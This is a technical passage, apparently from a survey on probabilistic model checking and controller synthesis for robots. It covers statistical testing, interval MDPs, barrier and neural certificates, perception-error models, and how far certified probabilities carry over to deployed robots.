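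The intervals are often much too wide at first. If all ten estimates are off by less than ε, the worst case for "c with left" is (0.58 − 1.5ε) / 0.8. To prove that this is at least 0.7, the engineer needs an ε of about 0.013, which takes almost 17,000 trials per pair instead of 1,199.

Ordinary confidence intervals are not valid if an engineer keeps collecting data and checking the result until the worst case exceeds λ, because each check adds another chance of error. The engineer can fix this by using an error probability of δ/2 for the first check, δ/4 for the second and so on. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) instead uses confidence sequences, which are intervals designed to remain valid together however often the engineer adds data, and implements several kinds in a tool for MDPs.

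### A list of possible environments

Sometimes the uncertainty is between a few specific environments, which might differ in where a chair stands. The engineer can then write one model for each possible environment. If the robot can find out which environment it is in before it starts, it can use a different controller for each.

*Policies Grow on Trees* (Andriushchenko, Češka et al., 2024) describes a robot that brings coffee to a desk. The robot scans the room as it enters and must reach the desk with probability at least 0.99. If a chair is in the upper left, the robot goes via the bottom right corner, and if the chair is on the right, it follows the left wall. If the chair is near the entrance, no controller meets the 0.99 requirement. A policy tree splits the environments into groups and gives each group either one controller that works for the whole group or a note that none exists.

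To build the tree, the program takes a group of environments and solves a game in which one player picks the robot's action and the other picks the environment in which the action takes place. There are three cases:

- If the first player can reach the desk with probability at least λ, this player's strategy works in every environment of the group.
- If the robot cannot reach λ even when both players cooperate, no environment in the group has a suitable controller.
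- Otherwise, the program splits the group and repeats the procedure on each part.

For a family of 94 million MDPs, this took 24 minutes and produced 246 controllers that together cover all of them. Solving the MDPs separately would have covered only 3.7% of them in 24 hours. The program also merges controllers that never conflict. In one model of a planetary rover, this reduced about 38,000 controllers to 69.

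The game's weakness is that the second player can change the environment during a run, and so can move the chair into the robot's path. This explains the earlier failure on Rocks-6-4, where the second player keeps moving the target away from the robot, so the program never finds the single controller that works in every environment. It produced 2,238 controllers instead and took about five times as long as solving each MDP separately.

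### When the robot does not know its environment

A robot that cannot tell which of several environments it is in needs one controller that works in all of them. SMPMC searches for such controllers with a SAT-based method. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) instead improves a controller gradually. A hidden-model POMDP is a finite set of POMDPs that have the same actions and observations, and one POMDP in the set is the real environment.

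Their method starts with a randomised finite-state controller and repeats two steps:

1. PAYNT finds the environment in which the current controller does worst, without going through the environments one by one.
2. The program adjusts the controller's action and memory probabilities in ten small steps, each in the direction that most improves the result in that environment.

Improving the controller for one environment can make it perform worse in another, so its worst-case value does not rise steadily. The program therefore keeps the best controller it has found. The check in the first step covers every environment, so this controller's worst-case value is guaranteed for the whole set, but the method may miss better controllers.

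In one example, a robot has to get past an obstacle that can be in any of three positions. The robot cannot see its own position and detects only whether there is an obstacle in its current row. A controller optimised for one obstacle position hits the obstacle at least once on average in at least one of the other two. The robust controller uses two memory nodes to determine where the obstacle is, and its chance of a collision is at most about 2% in any of the three.

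The researchers also tested what happens when the list is incomplete. In a larger obstacle problem with about 12,000 environments, they spent an hour of computing time optimising a controller for ten of them. Its worst result was −149 in those ten and −220 in the full set. An hour spent optimising for the full set gave a worst result of −206. On a benchmark with 1,600 environments, however, a controller optimised for ten did better on the full set than one optimised for all of them, perhaps because the larger set left time for fewer improvements. The method handled up to 131,000 environments.

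An engineer can't list every environment a robot will enter, but can treat the listed ones as a random sample of them all. Suppose the engineer chooses a controller before seeing the sample, and it meets λ in all n sampled environments. Then, with confidence 1 − β, the controller fails to meet λ in at most a fraction 1 − β^(1/n) of all environments. For n = 100 and β = 0.05, this bound is about 3%.

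If the engineer used the sample to choose the controller, the bound has to allow for every candidate that could have been chosen. For the 69 billion two-node controllers with four actions and six observations, the condition becomes 69 billion × (1 − r)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives r = 24%. This bound is crude because it ignores how the search works. *Scenario* methods derive sharper bounds from how strongly the solution depends on individual samples, and two more recent papers build on them. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) computes one controller for a finite sample and bounds the chance that it fails in a new environment. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) also accounts for the engineer knowing each sampled environment only through data. It combines this uncertainty with the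 uncertainty about new environments in a single guarantee, and lets the engineer accept a lower performance level in return for a lower risk of missing it.

### Testing whole runs

Statistical model checking estimates a controller's probability of success directly from test runs, usually in a simulator, without estimating the transition probabilities. *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues, 2014) notes that the simulator creates states only as a run reaches them, so the method also works for models too large to store. The number of runs depends only on the required error and confidence, so 738 runs again give an error below 0.05 with 95% confidence. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the method works particularly well if no choices remain open and the specification has a time limit, so that every run can end.

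If the engineer only needs a yes or no, a sequential test can be much quicker. For λ = 0.7, Wald's test can compare "at least 0.75" with "at most 0.65". After each run, it updates the ratio of the two hypotheses' likelihoods and stops when this ratio is high or low enough. With a 5% limit on each kind of error, a controller that succeeds with probability 0.9 passes after about 30 runs on average. If the true value lies between 0.65 and 0.75, as it does for "c with left", the error limits do not apply and the test may give either answer.

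For a single controller, testing whole runs usually takes less data than estimating a model. To distinguish 0.725 from 0.7, an engineer needs 2,952 runs, compared with the almost 17,000 trials per state and action above. But runs of one controller provide little information about another, whereas the intervals for a model apply to every candidate. Once the engineer has the 7,194 trials for the small robot, a search can check any number of controllers against the worst case without weakening the 95% confidence.

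### Choosing the luckiest candidate

A search that tests many candidates by simulation can accept a bad controller by luck, a problem that exact model checking does not have. Suppose a controller must succeed with probability at least 0.7, and the search accepts any candidate that succeeds in at least 70 of 100 runs. A candidate whose true success probability is 0.6 passes about 2.5% of the time. Among 1,000 such candidates, about 25 pass, and the best typically has about 75 successes. A search that stops at the first pass would accept one of these candidates after testing about 40 on average.

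If one of the 1,000 candidates were as good as "c with left", it would pass with a probability of about 0.75. The engineer would then have about 26 candidates that look good, but at most one of them would be good. D'Argenio and colleagues criticise an earlier algorithm because it keeps testing new controllers until one passes and will eventually accept a wrong one.

One remedy is to test the winner again with fresh runs, because the earlier runs helped to select it and no longer give a fair estimate. A single winner needs 738 fresh runs for an error below 0.05. If it fails and the engineer tests the next best, the confidence has to account for these repeated attempts too.

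The other remedy is to use enough runs per candidate that all the estimates are probably accurate at once. For M candidates, dividing δ by M gives ln(2M/δ) / (2ε²) runs per candidate. D'Argenio and colleagues use a slightly sharper formula for independent estimates, which reduces the runs per candidate from 2,120 to 2,115 when there are 1,000 candidates.

| Candidates | Runs per candidate | Total runs |
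| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 738 | 738 |
| 1,000 | 2,120 | 2.12 million |
| 69 billion | 5,729 | 3.9·10¹⁴ |

Correcting for 69 million times as many candidates takes less than three times as many runs per candidate. The total number of runs is large because the method tests bad candidates as thoroughly as good ones. To reduce it, the engineer can combine both remedies by screening 1,000 candidates with 100 runs each and then testing the 26 that pass with 1,390 fresh runs each, which is enough to correct for 26 candidates. This takes about 136,000 runs instead of 2.12 million, although the screening may discard a good candidate by chance.

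### Sampling controllers at random

A large design space contains too many controllers to test each one even once. *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) introduced a way to draw controllers at random without storing them. Each controller is represented by an integer. To choose an action, the program combines this integer with the states visited so far, applies a hash function, and uses the result as the seed of a random number generator. The same integer and history always give the same action, so the program can run one controller many times. For a memoryless controller, it combines the integer with only the current state.

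As in any search in random order, the chance of finding a good controller in a given number of draws depends only on how rare good controllers are. If one in 1,000 is good, 3,000 draws will include at least one good controller with a probability of about 0.95.

D'Argenio and colleagues save most of the runs by dropping weak controllers early. With a budget of 100,000 runs per round, their program works as follows:

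1. It runs 317 random controllers 317 times each, to get a rough idea of the best achievable probability.
2. It draws a new set of controllers and runs each only often enough that a good one should succeed about once. If the best probability seems to be 0.5, this means 50,000 controllers with two runs each. It keeps those with at least one success.
3. It divides the budget equally among the remaining controllers, discards the worse half, and repeats this with fresh runs until the estimates are accurate enough.

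For an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, their formula gives more than a 64-fold saving over testing every controller fully. In their experiments, they required an error below 0.01 with 99% confidence. Testing a single controller to that standard takes 26,492 runs, and 100,000 runs per round were enough. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling (extended version)* (2025) extends the sampling to several objectives.

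The stated confidence covers only the controllers that the program drew, so this kind of search is not complete.

### Using a learned model only as a guide

An engineer can also use an estimated model to find a controller without basing the guarantee on that model. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) builds an interval MDP from data, computes the controller with the best worst-case performance, and then certifies that controller directly from the data with a separate statistical result. The interval MDP is only a heuristic, so its intervals don't have to contain the true probabilities. Other methods do require this, including the one behind *DARSY* (2026), a tool that learns interval MDPs for systems with unknown dynamics.

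A poor model can then lead to a poor controller, but not to a false guarantee. The certificate also avoids the pessimism of assuming the worst value in every interval at once. However, it no longer applies if the engineer changes the controller or the specification, whereas valid intervals for the model could be reused.

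## Continuous motion and learned components

A robot's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so a model checker can't list all its states. An engineer can divide the state space into cells and check a finite model of them, or look for a function that proves the probability bound directly. Neural networks make both approaches harder, whether they choose the robot's actions or interpret its sensor data, because no short list of rules describes what a network does.

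### Dividing space into cells

Suppose a robot rolls along a track towards a loading zone between 1 m and 2 m from the start, with a ledge just beyond the zone. Each push moves the robot between 0.5 m and 1.5 m, with all distances equally likely. The robot succeeds if it stops in the zone, falls if it passes 2 m, and gets another push if it stops short of the zone. Integrating over the places where it might stop gives a success probability of 0.875 from the start.

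For a finite model, the engineer could treat the whole first metre as one cell. A push from either end of this cell reaches the zone with probability 0.5, and a push from the middle always does, so the probability lies in [0.5, 1]. The probability of falling lies in [0, 0.5]. In the worst case, the robot succeeds with probability 0.5. Smaller cells give better bounds:

| Cell width | Cells before the zone | Lower bound | Upper bound |
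| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 m | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 m | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.25 m | 4 | 0.813 | 0.938 |
| 0.125 m | 8 | 0.844 | 0.906 |

Riccardi, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization*, use this approach for systems with several dimensions and a choice of actions:

1. Divide the space into cells, so that each cell lies entirely inside or outside the goal, and likewise for the unsafe region.
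2. For every cell, action and next cell, compute the lowest and highest probability of landing in the next cell from any point of the current one.
3. Find the best worst-case controller for the resulting interval MDP, using robust value iteration.
4. While the robot runs, look up which cell it is in and apply the action chosen for that cell.

They prove that, for any controller obtained this way,

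lowest in the interval MDP ≤ probability in the continuous system ≤ highest in the interval MDP.

This is because the robot's true transition probabilities lie within the cell's intervals wherever it is inside the cell, so they are among nature's options in the interval MDP. Nature must be free to choose the probabilities again at every visit, because the robot can return to a cell at a different point.

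The method is sound but not complete. If the lower bound stays below λ, the cells may be too coarse. The theorem takes the equations of motion and the noise distribution as given, so it doesn't cover a robot that moves differently from its equations. It uses no test data, so it makes no assumption about unfamiliar inputs.

### Three experiments

Normally each action in the interval MDP stands for one input, such as a steering angle. Riccardi and colleagues make each action stand for a small range of inputs and compute the probability intervals over the whole range. Any input in the range then preserves the guarantee, so while the robot runs, a second program can pick the one that minimizes its objective. That program uses model predictive control, which plans a few steps ahead, applies the first input and plans again.

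They tested this on a double integrator (an object pushed either way along a line), an underpowered car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and a car that steers around obstacles. The fourth and fifth columns give the guaranteed probability of success, and the last gives the reduction in a cost that combines control effort with distance from the target.

| Problem | Cells | Time to build the model | Exact inputs | Ranges of inputs | Cost saved |
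| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Double integrator | 441 | 7 s | 0.999 | 0.898 | 12% |
| Hill-climbing car | 50,400 | 12 min | 0.991 | 0.987 | 53% |
| Steered car | 4,400 | 19 s | 0.997 | 0.992 | 2% |

The hill-climbing car loses very little safety for a large saving. But making the ranges too wide can greatly weaken the guarantee. For the steered car, widening them by another third lowered it from 0.992 to 0.121. For the double integrator, the paper lists a bound of 0.892 for one range and 0.898 for a wider one that contains it. Widening a range can't raise the bound, so one of these figures must be slightly off.

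Planning took about 7 seconds per step for the hill-climbing car, which is too slow for most real vehicles. If the planner finds no solution, the robot can apply any input in the range and the guarantee will still hold.

The steered car has 35 actions, so the interval MDP has about 10⁶⁷⁹⁴ memoryless controllers. Robust value iteration finds the best one without enumerating them because the controller sees which cell the car is in. A car with poor sensors would need both the division into cells and the search methods for partial observation.

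### Growth with dimension

A grid with 20 divisions per dimension has 20 cells for a position on a line, 400 for a position on a floor, and 160,000 for a vehicle's state made up of two position coordinates, a heading and a speed. A drone's state has twelve dimensions, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation, so even ten divisions per dimension give 10¹² cells. Halving the cell width doubles the number of cells in one dimension, but multiplies it by 16 in four dimensions and by 4,096 in twelve.

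Badings and Abate found a controller for a four-dimensional vehicle model on a laptop, using 320,000 cells and 49 actions. The interval MDP had 205 million transitions and took nine minutes to build and five to solve. The controller was guaranteed to succeed with probability at least 0.996, and it succeeded in all 10,000 simulated runs. This implies, with 95% confidence, a failure probability below about 0.03%, so the guaranteed bound of 0.4% was probably quite pessimistic.

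They then assumed that the vehicle's steering sensitivity and drag coefficient were known only to lie between 0.8 and 0.9. The model grew to 354 million transitions, but the guarantee fell only to 0.995. With a range of 0.7 to 1.0, the intervals became so wide that the model gave no useful guarantee.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a function V that assigns a number to every state, roughly measuring how dangerous the state is. It must satisfy three conditions:

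- V(x) ≥ 0 for every state x
- V(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state x
- E[V(x′)] ≤ V(x) for every state x where the run has not yet ended, where x′ is the next state and E is the expected value

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from x0 is then at most V(x0), because the expected value of V never rises during a run and V reaches at least 1 on every run that becomes unsafe. A process whose expected value never rises is a supermartingale, so these functions are also called supermartingale certificates. The upper-bound test in optimistic value iteration applies the same inequality to a list of values instead of a function.

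For the robot on the track, let V be 0.125 up to the half-metre mark, x − 0.5 from there to the loading zone, 0 in the zone and 1 beyond the ledge. From 0.8 m, the robot falls with probability 0.3 and otherwise lands in the zone, so the expected value of V after the push is 0.3, which equals V(0.8). From the start, half of all pushes reach the zone and the rest end between 0.5 m and 1 m, where V averages 0.25, so the expected value is 0.125. The third condition holds at both points and everywhere else before the zone, so the robot falls with probability at most 0.125. This bound equals the exact answer, and deriving it does not require dividing the track into cells.

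These conditions show only that the robot is unlikely to become unsafe. A parked robot satisfies them because V never changes. A proof that the robot also reaches its goal requires V to fall on average by at least some fixed amount at each step until the robot gets there. This requirement serves the same purpose as the ranks in certificates for finite chains.

When noise never stops, the third condition may be impossible to satisfy. Suppose a robot follows a line on the floor. At each step, it halves its sideways offset x but also picks up a random error with a standard deviation of 1 cm. An offset of 10 cm is unsafe. With V(x) = x²/100, the expected next value is (x²/4 + 1)/100, so V rises by 0.01 on average when the robot is exactly on the line. The engineer can allow V to rise by up to c per step, but the bound then applies only to a limited number of steps T:

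P(unsafe within T steps) ≤ V(x0) + c · T.

For ten steps from the centre of the line, this gives a bound of 0.1. If the errors follow a normal distribution, V(x) = x⁴/10,000 also works, with c = 0.00036, and lowers the bound to 0.0036. The true probability is less than one in a trillion. A weak bound may therefore come from a poor choice of V rather than a dangerous controller.

### Learning a controller together with its certificate

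For complicated systems, nobody knows how to write down a good V, so researchers train a neural network to represent it. *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems*, by Chatterjee, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2023), alternates between training and checking. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) uses the same loop:

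1. The learner trains two networks, one for the controller and one for the certificate, to satisfy the inequalities at sampled states.
2. The verifier checks slightly stricter inequalities on a grid. The extra margin covers the states between the grid points.
3. If every check succeeds, the controller has its guarantee.
4. If a check fails only because the grid is too coarse, the verifier refines the grid there. If it finds a real violation, it returns the violating states to the learner for more training.

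The 2024 method learns the logarithm of the certificate V. If V is at most 1 at the start, it must be at least 1/(1 − λ) in the unsafe states. With λ = 0.9999, V must rise from 1 to 10,000, but its logarithm rises only from 0 to about 9.2. A flatter function changes less between grid points, so a coarser grid is enough.

This loop resembles counterexample-guided search, but its counterexamples are weaker. A violation only influences the next round of training, so a later network may fail at the same state again, whereas a conflict removes candidates for good. A violation also doesn't show that the controller is bad, because the certificate may be the problem. The result is sound if the loop ends, but while it keeps running, the engineer learns nothing about whether a suitable controller exists. However, the method can search through networks with continuous weights, which no one could enumerate.

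The verifier's grid still grows exponentially with dimension, but it can be fine in some places and coarse in others, and the verifier doesn't have to store transitions between cells.

*Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends the approach to systems that evolve continuously in time, such as an inverted pendulum under a neural controller. It replaces the grid check with interval-bound propagation, which computes the range of a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. *VeRecycle* (2025) identifies which of a certificate's guarantees an engineer can keep after the system changes.

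### Verifying a neural controller

An engineer who already has a neural controller has only one candidate to check, but the chain it induces may be too large to build. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) groups states that satisfy the same conditions, such as x + y ≤ 1, from a list. The list starts with only the condition that defines an unsafe state. For each group and action, a solver determines whether the network chooses that action in at least one state of the group. The method then computes the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state in the smaller model formed by these groups.

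If that probability is within the limit, the network is safe. Otherwise, the program collects the most likely unsafe paths until their total probability exceeds the limit, then checks whether they show a real violation. They don't if the paths are impossible in the original system, if the network never chooses the actions they need, or if no single starting state allows enough of them to exceed the limit. The program then adds conditions that split the groups more finely and tries again. Because the number of states is finite, the procedure eventually ends.

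The researchers tested networks with two hidden layers on stacking blocks, sliding puzzles and transporting packages. Each run had a limit of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | Neurons per layer | Highest probability of becoming unsafe | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 blocks | 16 | 0.37 to 0.41 | 18 s |
| 4 blocks | 32 | 0.25 to 0.27 | 33 s |
| 4 blocks | 64 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 2.1 h |
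| 6 blocks | 32 | 0.27 to 0.30 | 4 h |
| 8 blocks | 32 | 0.95 to 1 | 8.7 h |
| Transport | 16 | 0.1 to 1 | unfinished |

The program finished on 16 of 32 instances. In ten of these, it showed that the network can become unsafe with probability at least 0.95 from some starting state, so it was mostly useful for exposing bad controllers. Vinzent and colleagues also translated the networks into the input languages of five general model checkers, including Storm and PRISM. Storm solved one instance, and the other four solved none.

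This guarantee doesn't depend on which states were used to train the network, because the solver covers every state that satisfies the starting condition. But the method needs a complete model with known probabilities and whole-number state variables, and the controller must observe the state exactly. The networks are also very small. One with 64 neurons per layer has a few thousand weights, while networks that process camera images usually have millions.

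### Modelling a perception network by its errors

It is much harder to describe mathematically every image a camera might produce. In *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024) leave the perception network unchanged, measure how often it is wrong, and design a controller that allows for these errors.

In their main example, a robot travels between waypoints and may meet another moving machine. A network uses the machine's relative position and motion to predict whether the two are on a collision course, and the controller decides whether to go or wait. A runtime check also reports whether the network is at least 80% confident in its prediction. The researchers counted the outcomes on 49,000 test inputs:

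| True situation | Confidence check | Network predicts a collision | Network predicts no collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collision course | passed | 2,302 | 180 |
| Collision course | failed | 2,786 | 353 |
| No collision course | passed | 1,266 | 25,095 |
| No collision course | failed | 8,447 | 8,571 |

When the robot is on a collision course, it therefore gets a confident but false all-clear with probability 180 / 5,621, or 3.2%. The paper's worked example gives 7% because it divides by only the 2,482 inputs that passed the check, but its general formula divides by all 5,621.

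The engineer starts with a Markov chain in which the controller knows the true situation. The program then replaces this knowledge with the network's prediction and the result of the check, using the measured probabilities. In the paper's model, another machine is nearby with probability 0.8 and is then on a collision course with probability 0.25. A journey to the next waypoint takes 9.95 seconds, each wait adds 5 and a collision adds 2.57. Some simple controllers would perform as follows with the measured error rates:

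| When the robot waits | Probability of no collision | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| never | 0.80 | 10.5 s |
| if the network confidently predicts a collision | 0.87 | 10.8 s |
| if the network predicts a collision | 0.97 | 12.3 s |
| unless the network confidently predicts no collision | 0.99 | 14.0 s |
| if a collision is really coming (perfect perception) | 1 | 11.2 s |

The requirement is a probability of at least 0.9, so the first two fail. Calinescu and colleagues also allow controllers that choose at random, with a separate probability of waiting for each combination of prediction and check result. Each of these four probabilities can be 0, 0.1 and so on up to 1, which gives 11⁴ = 14,641 candidates, few enough to check one by one with PRISM. With a second runtime check, there are eight probabilities and 214 million combinations.

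The second check tests whether a small change to the input would alter the prediction. Using both checks gave the best trade-offs between safety and speed. Adding a check provably never makes the best controller worse, because the controller can ignore it. Even a check that is always wrong would help, since the controller could reverse its result.

The model treats the network's errors on successive observations as independent. This may be too optimistic if the robot waits and then sees almost the same scene, because a network that missed a danger once may well miss it again.

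### Errors that the measured rates hide

Calinescu and colleagues assume that the test inputs are representative of what the robot will encounter, and they treat the measured error rates as exact. Hoeffding's inequality puts the rate of confident false all-clears between about 1.4% and 5%, with 95% confidence. At 5%, the most cautious controller in the table would have a collision probability of 1.8% instead of 1.2%.

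Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, warn that a model built from plain error rates can make an unsafe system appear safe, both because data are limited and because error rates vary within a cell. Suppose a car's detector recognises an obstacle 99% of the time at 10 m but only 81% at 20 m. If one cell covers both distances, an average of 90% is too optimistic for a car at the far end. Their method estimates how the detection rate changes within each cell, adds confidence intervals, and produces an interval MDP that is conservative with high probability. They tested it on automatic emergency braking in a driving simulator, using the object detector YOLO11, and found that their model was conservative while simpler ones were not.

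The confidence intervals account for random sampling error, but not for a change in the conditions the samples come from. If all the test images show dry roads, adding more of them provides no information about snow. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate error model for each environmental condition, but this helps only with conditions the engineer has data for.

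*Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) adapts the approach of Calinescu and colleagues to changing environments. After the perception network is updated, the method measures the new network's uncertainty and uses this to compute a new controller while the system is in use. Until that controller is ready, the robot runs without a valid guarantee.

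## What a certified probability says about a deployed agent

Suppose an engineer accepts "c with left" for the small robot at λ = 0.7, and a verified program has checked the certificate. The engineer then has a proof of this statement:

In the model M, if the controller σ chooses every action, the runs that satisfy the formula φ have a total probability of at least λ.

The certified probability is about the model M, the controller σ and the formula φ, not a physical robot. It is relevant to the robot's safety only if four more conditions hold. The model must match the robot and its surroundings, the formula must cover the harm people want to avoid, and the robot's software must carry out the controller correctly. The surroundings must also not change, or react to the robot, in ways the model leaves out. The proof assumes all four conditions, so the engineer needs separate evidence for each.

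### How each condition can fail

A model can be wrong because the engineer left something out. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) describes robots that patrolled offices and assisted in a care home, using an MDP to plan their routes. The MDP covers how likely the robot is to get from one place to the next and how long this takes. One run ended when a decorator switched the robot off, an event that such a model does not include.

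A formula can be too weak to rule out the harm it was meant to prevent. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found an example in a client program for Chapar, a data store that keeps copies on several servers. In the program, a user uploads a photo and then a post announcing it, and anyone who sees the post should also find the photo. The programmer should have checked for the photo, but instead checked that the post was not empty. Because this check ran only if the post read "Uploaded", it could never fail, and verifying it proved nothing about the photo. Similarly, if an engineer labels only the states where a robot hits a wall as "crash", a robot that runs into people can satisfy G ¬crash with probability 1.

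The same study shows how software can depart from a verified design. Verdi, another system with copies on several servers, has a machine-checked proof of its protocol. After a restart, a Verdi server loads a saved snapshot of its data. If the operating system temporarily could not open the file, for instance because too many files were open, the code treated the snapshot as missing. The server then answered requests as if the earlier operations had never happened.

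People can also change their behaviour in response to a robot. Suppose a delivery robot has to pass ten doorways and gives up if people block it three times in a row at any of them. At first, people block each attempt with probability 0.1, so the robot gets through all ten doorways with probability (1 − 0.1³)¹⁰ = 0.99. Once the staff learn that the robot always gives way, they stop waiting for it. If they now block each attempt with probability 0.4, the same controller succeeds with probability only 0.52.

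An engineer can model such reactions as a game in which other people also make choices. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, researchers have used such games to analyse attackers and defenders in computer networks. But the worst case over everything people could do is often useless. If the staff may block every attempt, the robot's worst-case probability of success is zero, so the engineer has to add an assumption that limits what the staff can do.

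If the assumptions hold on at least a fraction 1 − α of runs, and the robot succeeds on those runs with probability at least λ, its overall probability of success is at least λ(1 − α). Each of the seven runs that Hawes and colleagues completed in 2015 ended with a fault or an intervention. The runs lasted about 62 days in total, so the robots were interrupted about once every 214 hours. If interruptions are equally likely at any time, a half-hour task is interrupted with probability 0.0023. With this value as α, a route that succeeds with probability 0.9999 in the model has an overall guarantee of about 0.9976, and even a perfect route would have a guarantee of only 0.9977.

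### Predictions and field trials

Few experiments compare a computed probability with how often a physical robot succeeds. *Temporal Logic Motion Planning and Control With Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta, 2012) compares the two for a small wheeled robot in a foam-walled maze of corridors and intersections. The robot could follow a corridor, turn left, turn right or go straight. It sometimes took the wrong exit at an intersection because its laser scanner did not pick out the correct corridor.

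The researchers built an MDP with 34 states. The result of a turn depends on which way the robot is facing, and therefore on where it came from, so each state records both the current region and the previous one. To estimate the transition probabilities, they simulated every available action 500 times in every state. They then computed the best controller for two tasks:

- The robot reaches its destination through safe regions only, except that it may also use "relatively safe" regions where medical supplies are available. The best controller succeeds with probability 0.227.
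- The robot may use all safe and relatively safe regions. The best controller succeeds with probability 0.674.

Dropping the condition about medical supplies therefore almost tripled the probability of success. The first result also shows that a guarantee can be correct even when the robot performs poorly, since the best controller still fails more than three times out of four.

When the researchers ran both controllers on the real robot, statistical tests at the 95% level found no difference between the real and simulated results. This supports the model, but detecting small differences takes many trials. An engineer would need more than 300 real runs to reliably distinguish a success probability of 0.674 from one of 0.6. The third decimal place in 0.674 also means little, because each transition probability estimated from 500 simulations can be off by up to about 0.04, at 95% confidence.

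The model assumes that the robot always knows which region it is in. Lahijanian and colleagues made this true by placing a line of radio tags at every boundary for the robot to read as it crossed. Changing the environment to fit the model can be easier than extending the model, at least indoors.

An underwater vehicle cannot rely on such tags everywhere, and its estimate of its own position can be off by 10% to 30% of the distance it has travelled. Budd, Salavasidis and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Planning for AUV Data Harvesting from Smart Underwater Sensor Networks*, avoided a POMDP by defining the vehicle's underwater location as the set of sensors it can currently communicate with. The vehicle can always determine this set, even without its coordinates. They computed a controller with PRISM before the mission and stored it on the vehicle as a lookup table of about 1 GB.

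They tested it in Loch Ness, where the vehicle had 75 minutes to collect data from five sensors, with no advance information about how much valuable data each one held. The hand-designed alternative toured the sensors and was meant to spend equal time at each.

| Controller | Value collected in the real run | Average of 20 simulated runs | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computed from the MDP | 8,860 | 7,939 | 800 |
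| Hand-designed | 5,256 | 5,527 | 1,454 |

The computed controller skipped the most distant sensor because staying near the others and the finish had a higher expected value. Both real results are close to the simulated averages, but each controller had only one real run. The researchers had also tuned the simulator to reasonably match the trial conditions, so the agreement is not an independent test. The trial did not test a probability threshold, because the controller maximises the expected value of the data.

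The STRANDS robots operated for much longer, working for 104 days and covering 116 km in four deployments. They logged whether each attempt to drive between two places succeeded and how long it took, and used these logs to update the MDP's probabilities for different times of day. They then prioritized routes that were quick and had rarely failed.

| Deployment | Separate runs | Longest run | Share of permitted working time spent on tasks |
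| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Care home, 2014 | 18 | 7 days | 39% |
| Offices, 2014 | 18 | 7 days | 18% |
| Care home, 2015 | 5 | 15 days | 54% |
| Offices, 2015 | 2 | 28 days | 51% |

Hawes and colleagues attribute most of the failures in 2014 to their own software, which crashed or got stuck. After they made it more robust, most of the remaining failures came from things like USB drivers, power cables and networks. The 28-day run ended when the motors stopped responding to commands, a problem that a firmware update later fixed. These figures show that a robot can plan with a learned MDP for weeks in a busy building. They measure how long the robots ran and how much they worked, not how often the predictions came true, so they don't show how accurate the computed probabilities were.

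### Bugs in formally verified systems

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs: Chapar, Verdi and IronFleet. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system, two were in specifications, and three were in the verification tools. They found no protocol bugs, although they searched for them specifically and even mature unverified systems have many such bugs.

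Most of the eleven bugs in the connecting code came from false assumptions about its surroundings. Chapar's servers relied on the network to deliver every message exactly once, but they used a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. Verdi's servers relied on a single read to return a client's whole request. Nine of the eleven bugs could make a server crash or hang, which is serious for systems meant to keep working when individual machines fail.

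One of Verdi's crashes occurred in code generated from the verified part. When a server recovered after missing more than 500,000 requests, another server ran out of stack memory while listing the missed requests. The function was logically correct, but the proof did not cover memory use. Two of the bugs in the verification tools could make the tools accept incorrect programs.

The sample is small, and all three systems were research prototypes. None of them controls a robot or has a probabilistic guarantee. But a robot's controller depends on similar connecting code to turn sensor readings into observations and actions into motor commands. If this code passes on an old camera image as a new one, the robot will choose its actions for a state it has already left.

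Other verified systems have done well under attack. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a UK research programme, cites a project by the US defence research agency DARPA. The project's verified components, including the operating-system kernel seL4, withstood sustained attempts to break into real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter.

The bug study also suggests an easy way to test a specification. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer filtered out duplicate requests, and the changed program still passed verification, so the specification did not require the filtering. IronFleet's developers already knew this and did not consider filtering part of the property they were proving, but a programmer who relied on the proof could easily have assumed that it was.

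An engineer can break a controller on purpose in the same way. If the small robot turns right instead of left in the narrow passage, its probability of success drops from 0.725 to 0.6125, so the formula is sensitive to this change. If the engineer switches off the robot's warning signal and the computed probability stays the same, the model and formula do not cover the signal.

Testing the connecting code separately also helps. The researchers built a toolkit that duplicates and reorders messages, interrupts disk writes and makes system calls fail, among other tests. It can detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

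### Checking assumptions while the agent runs

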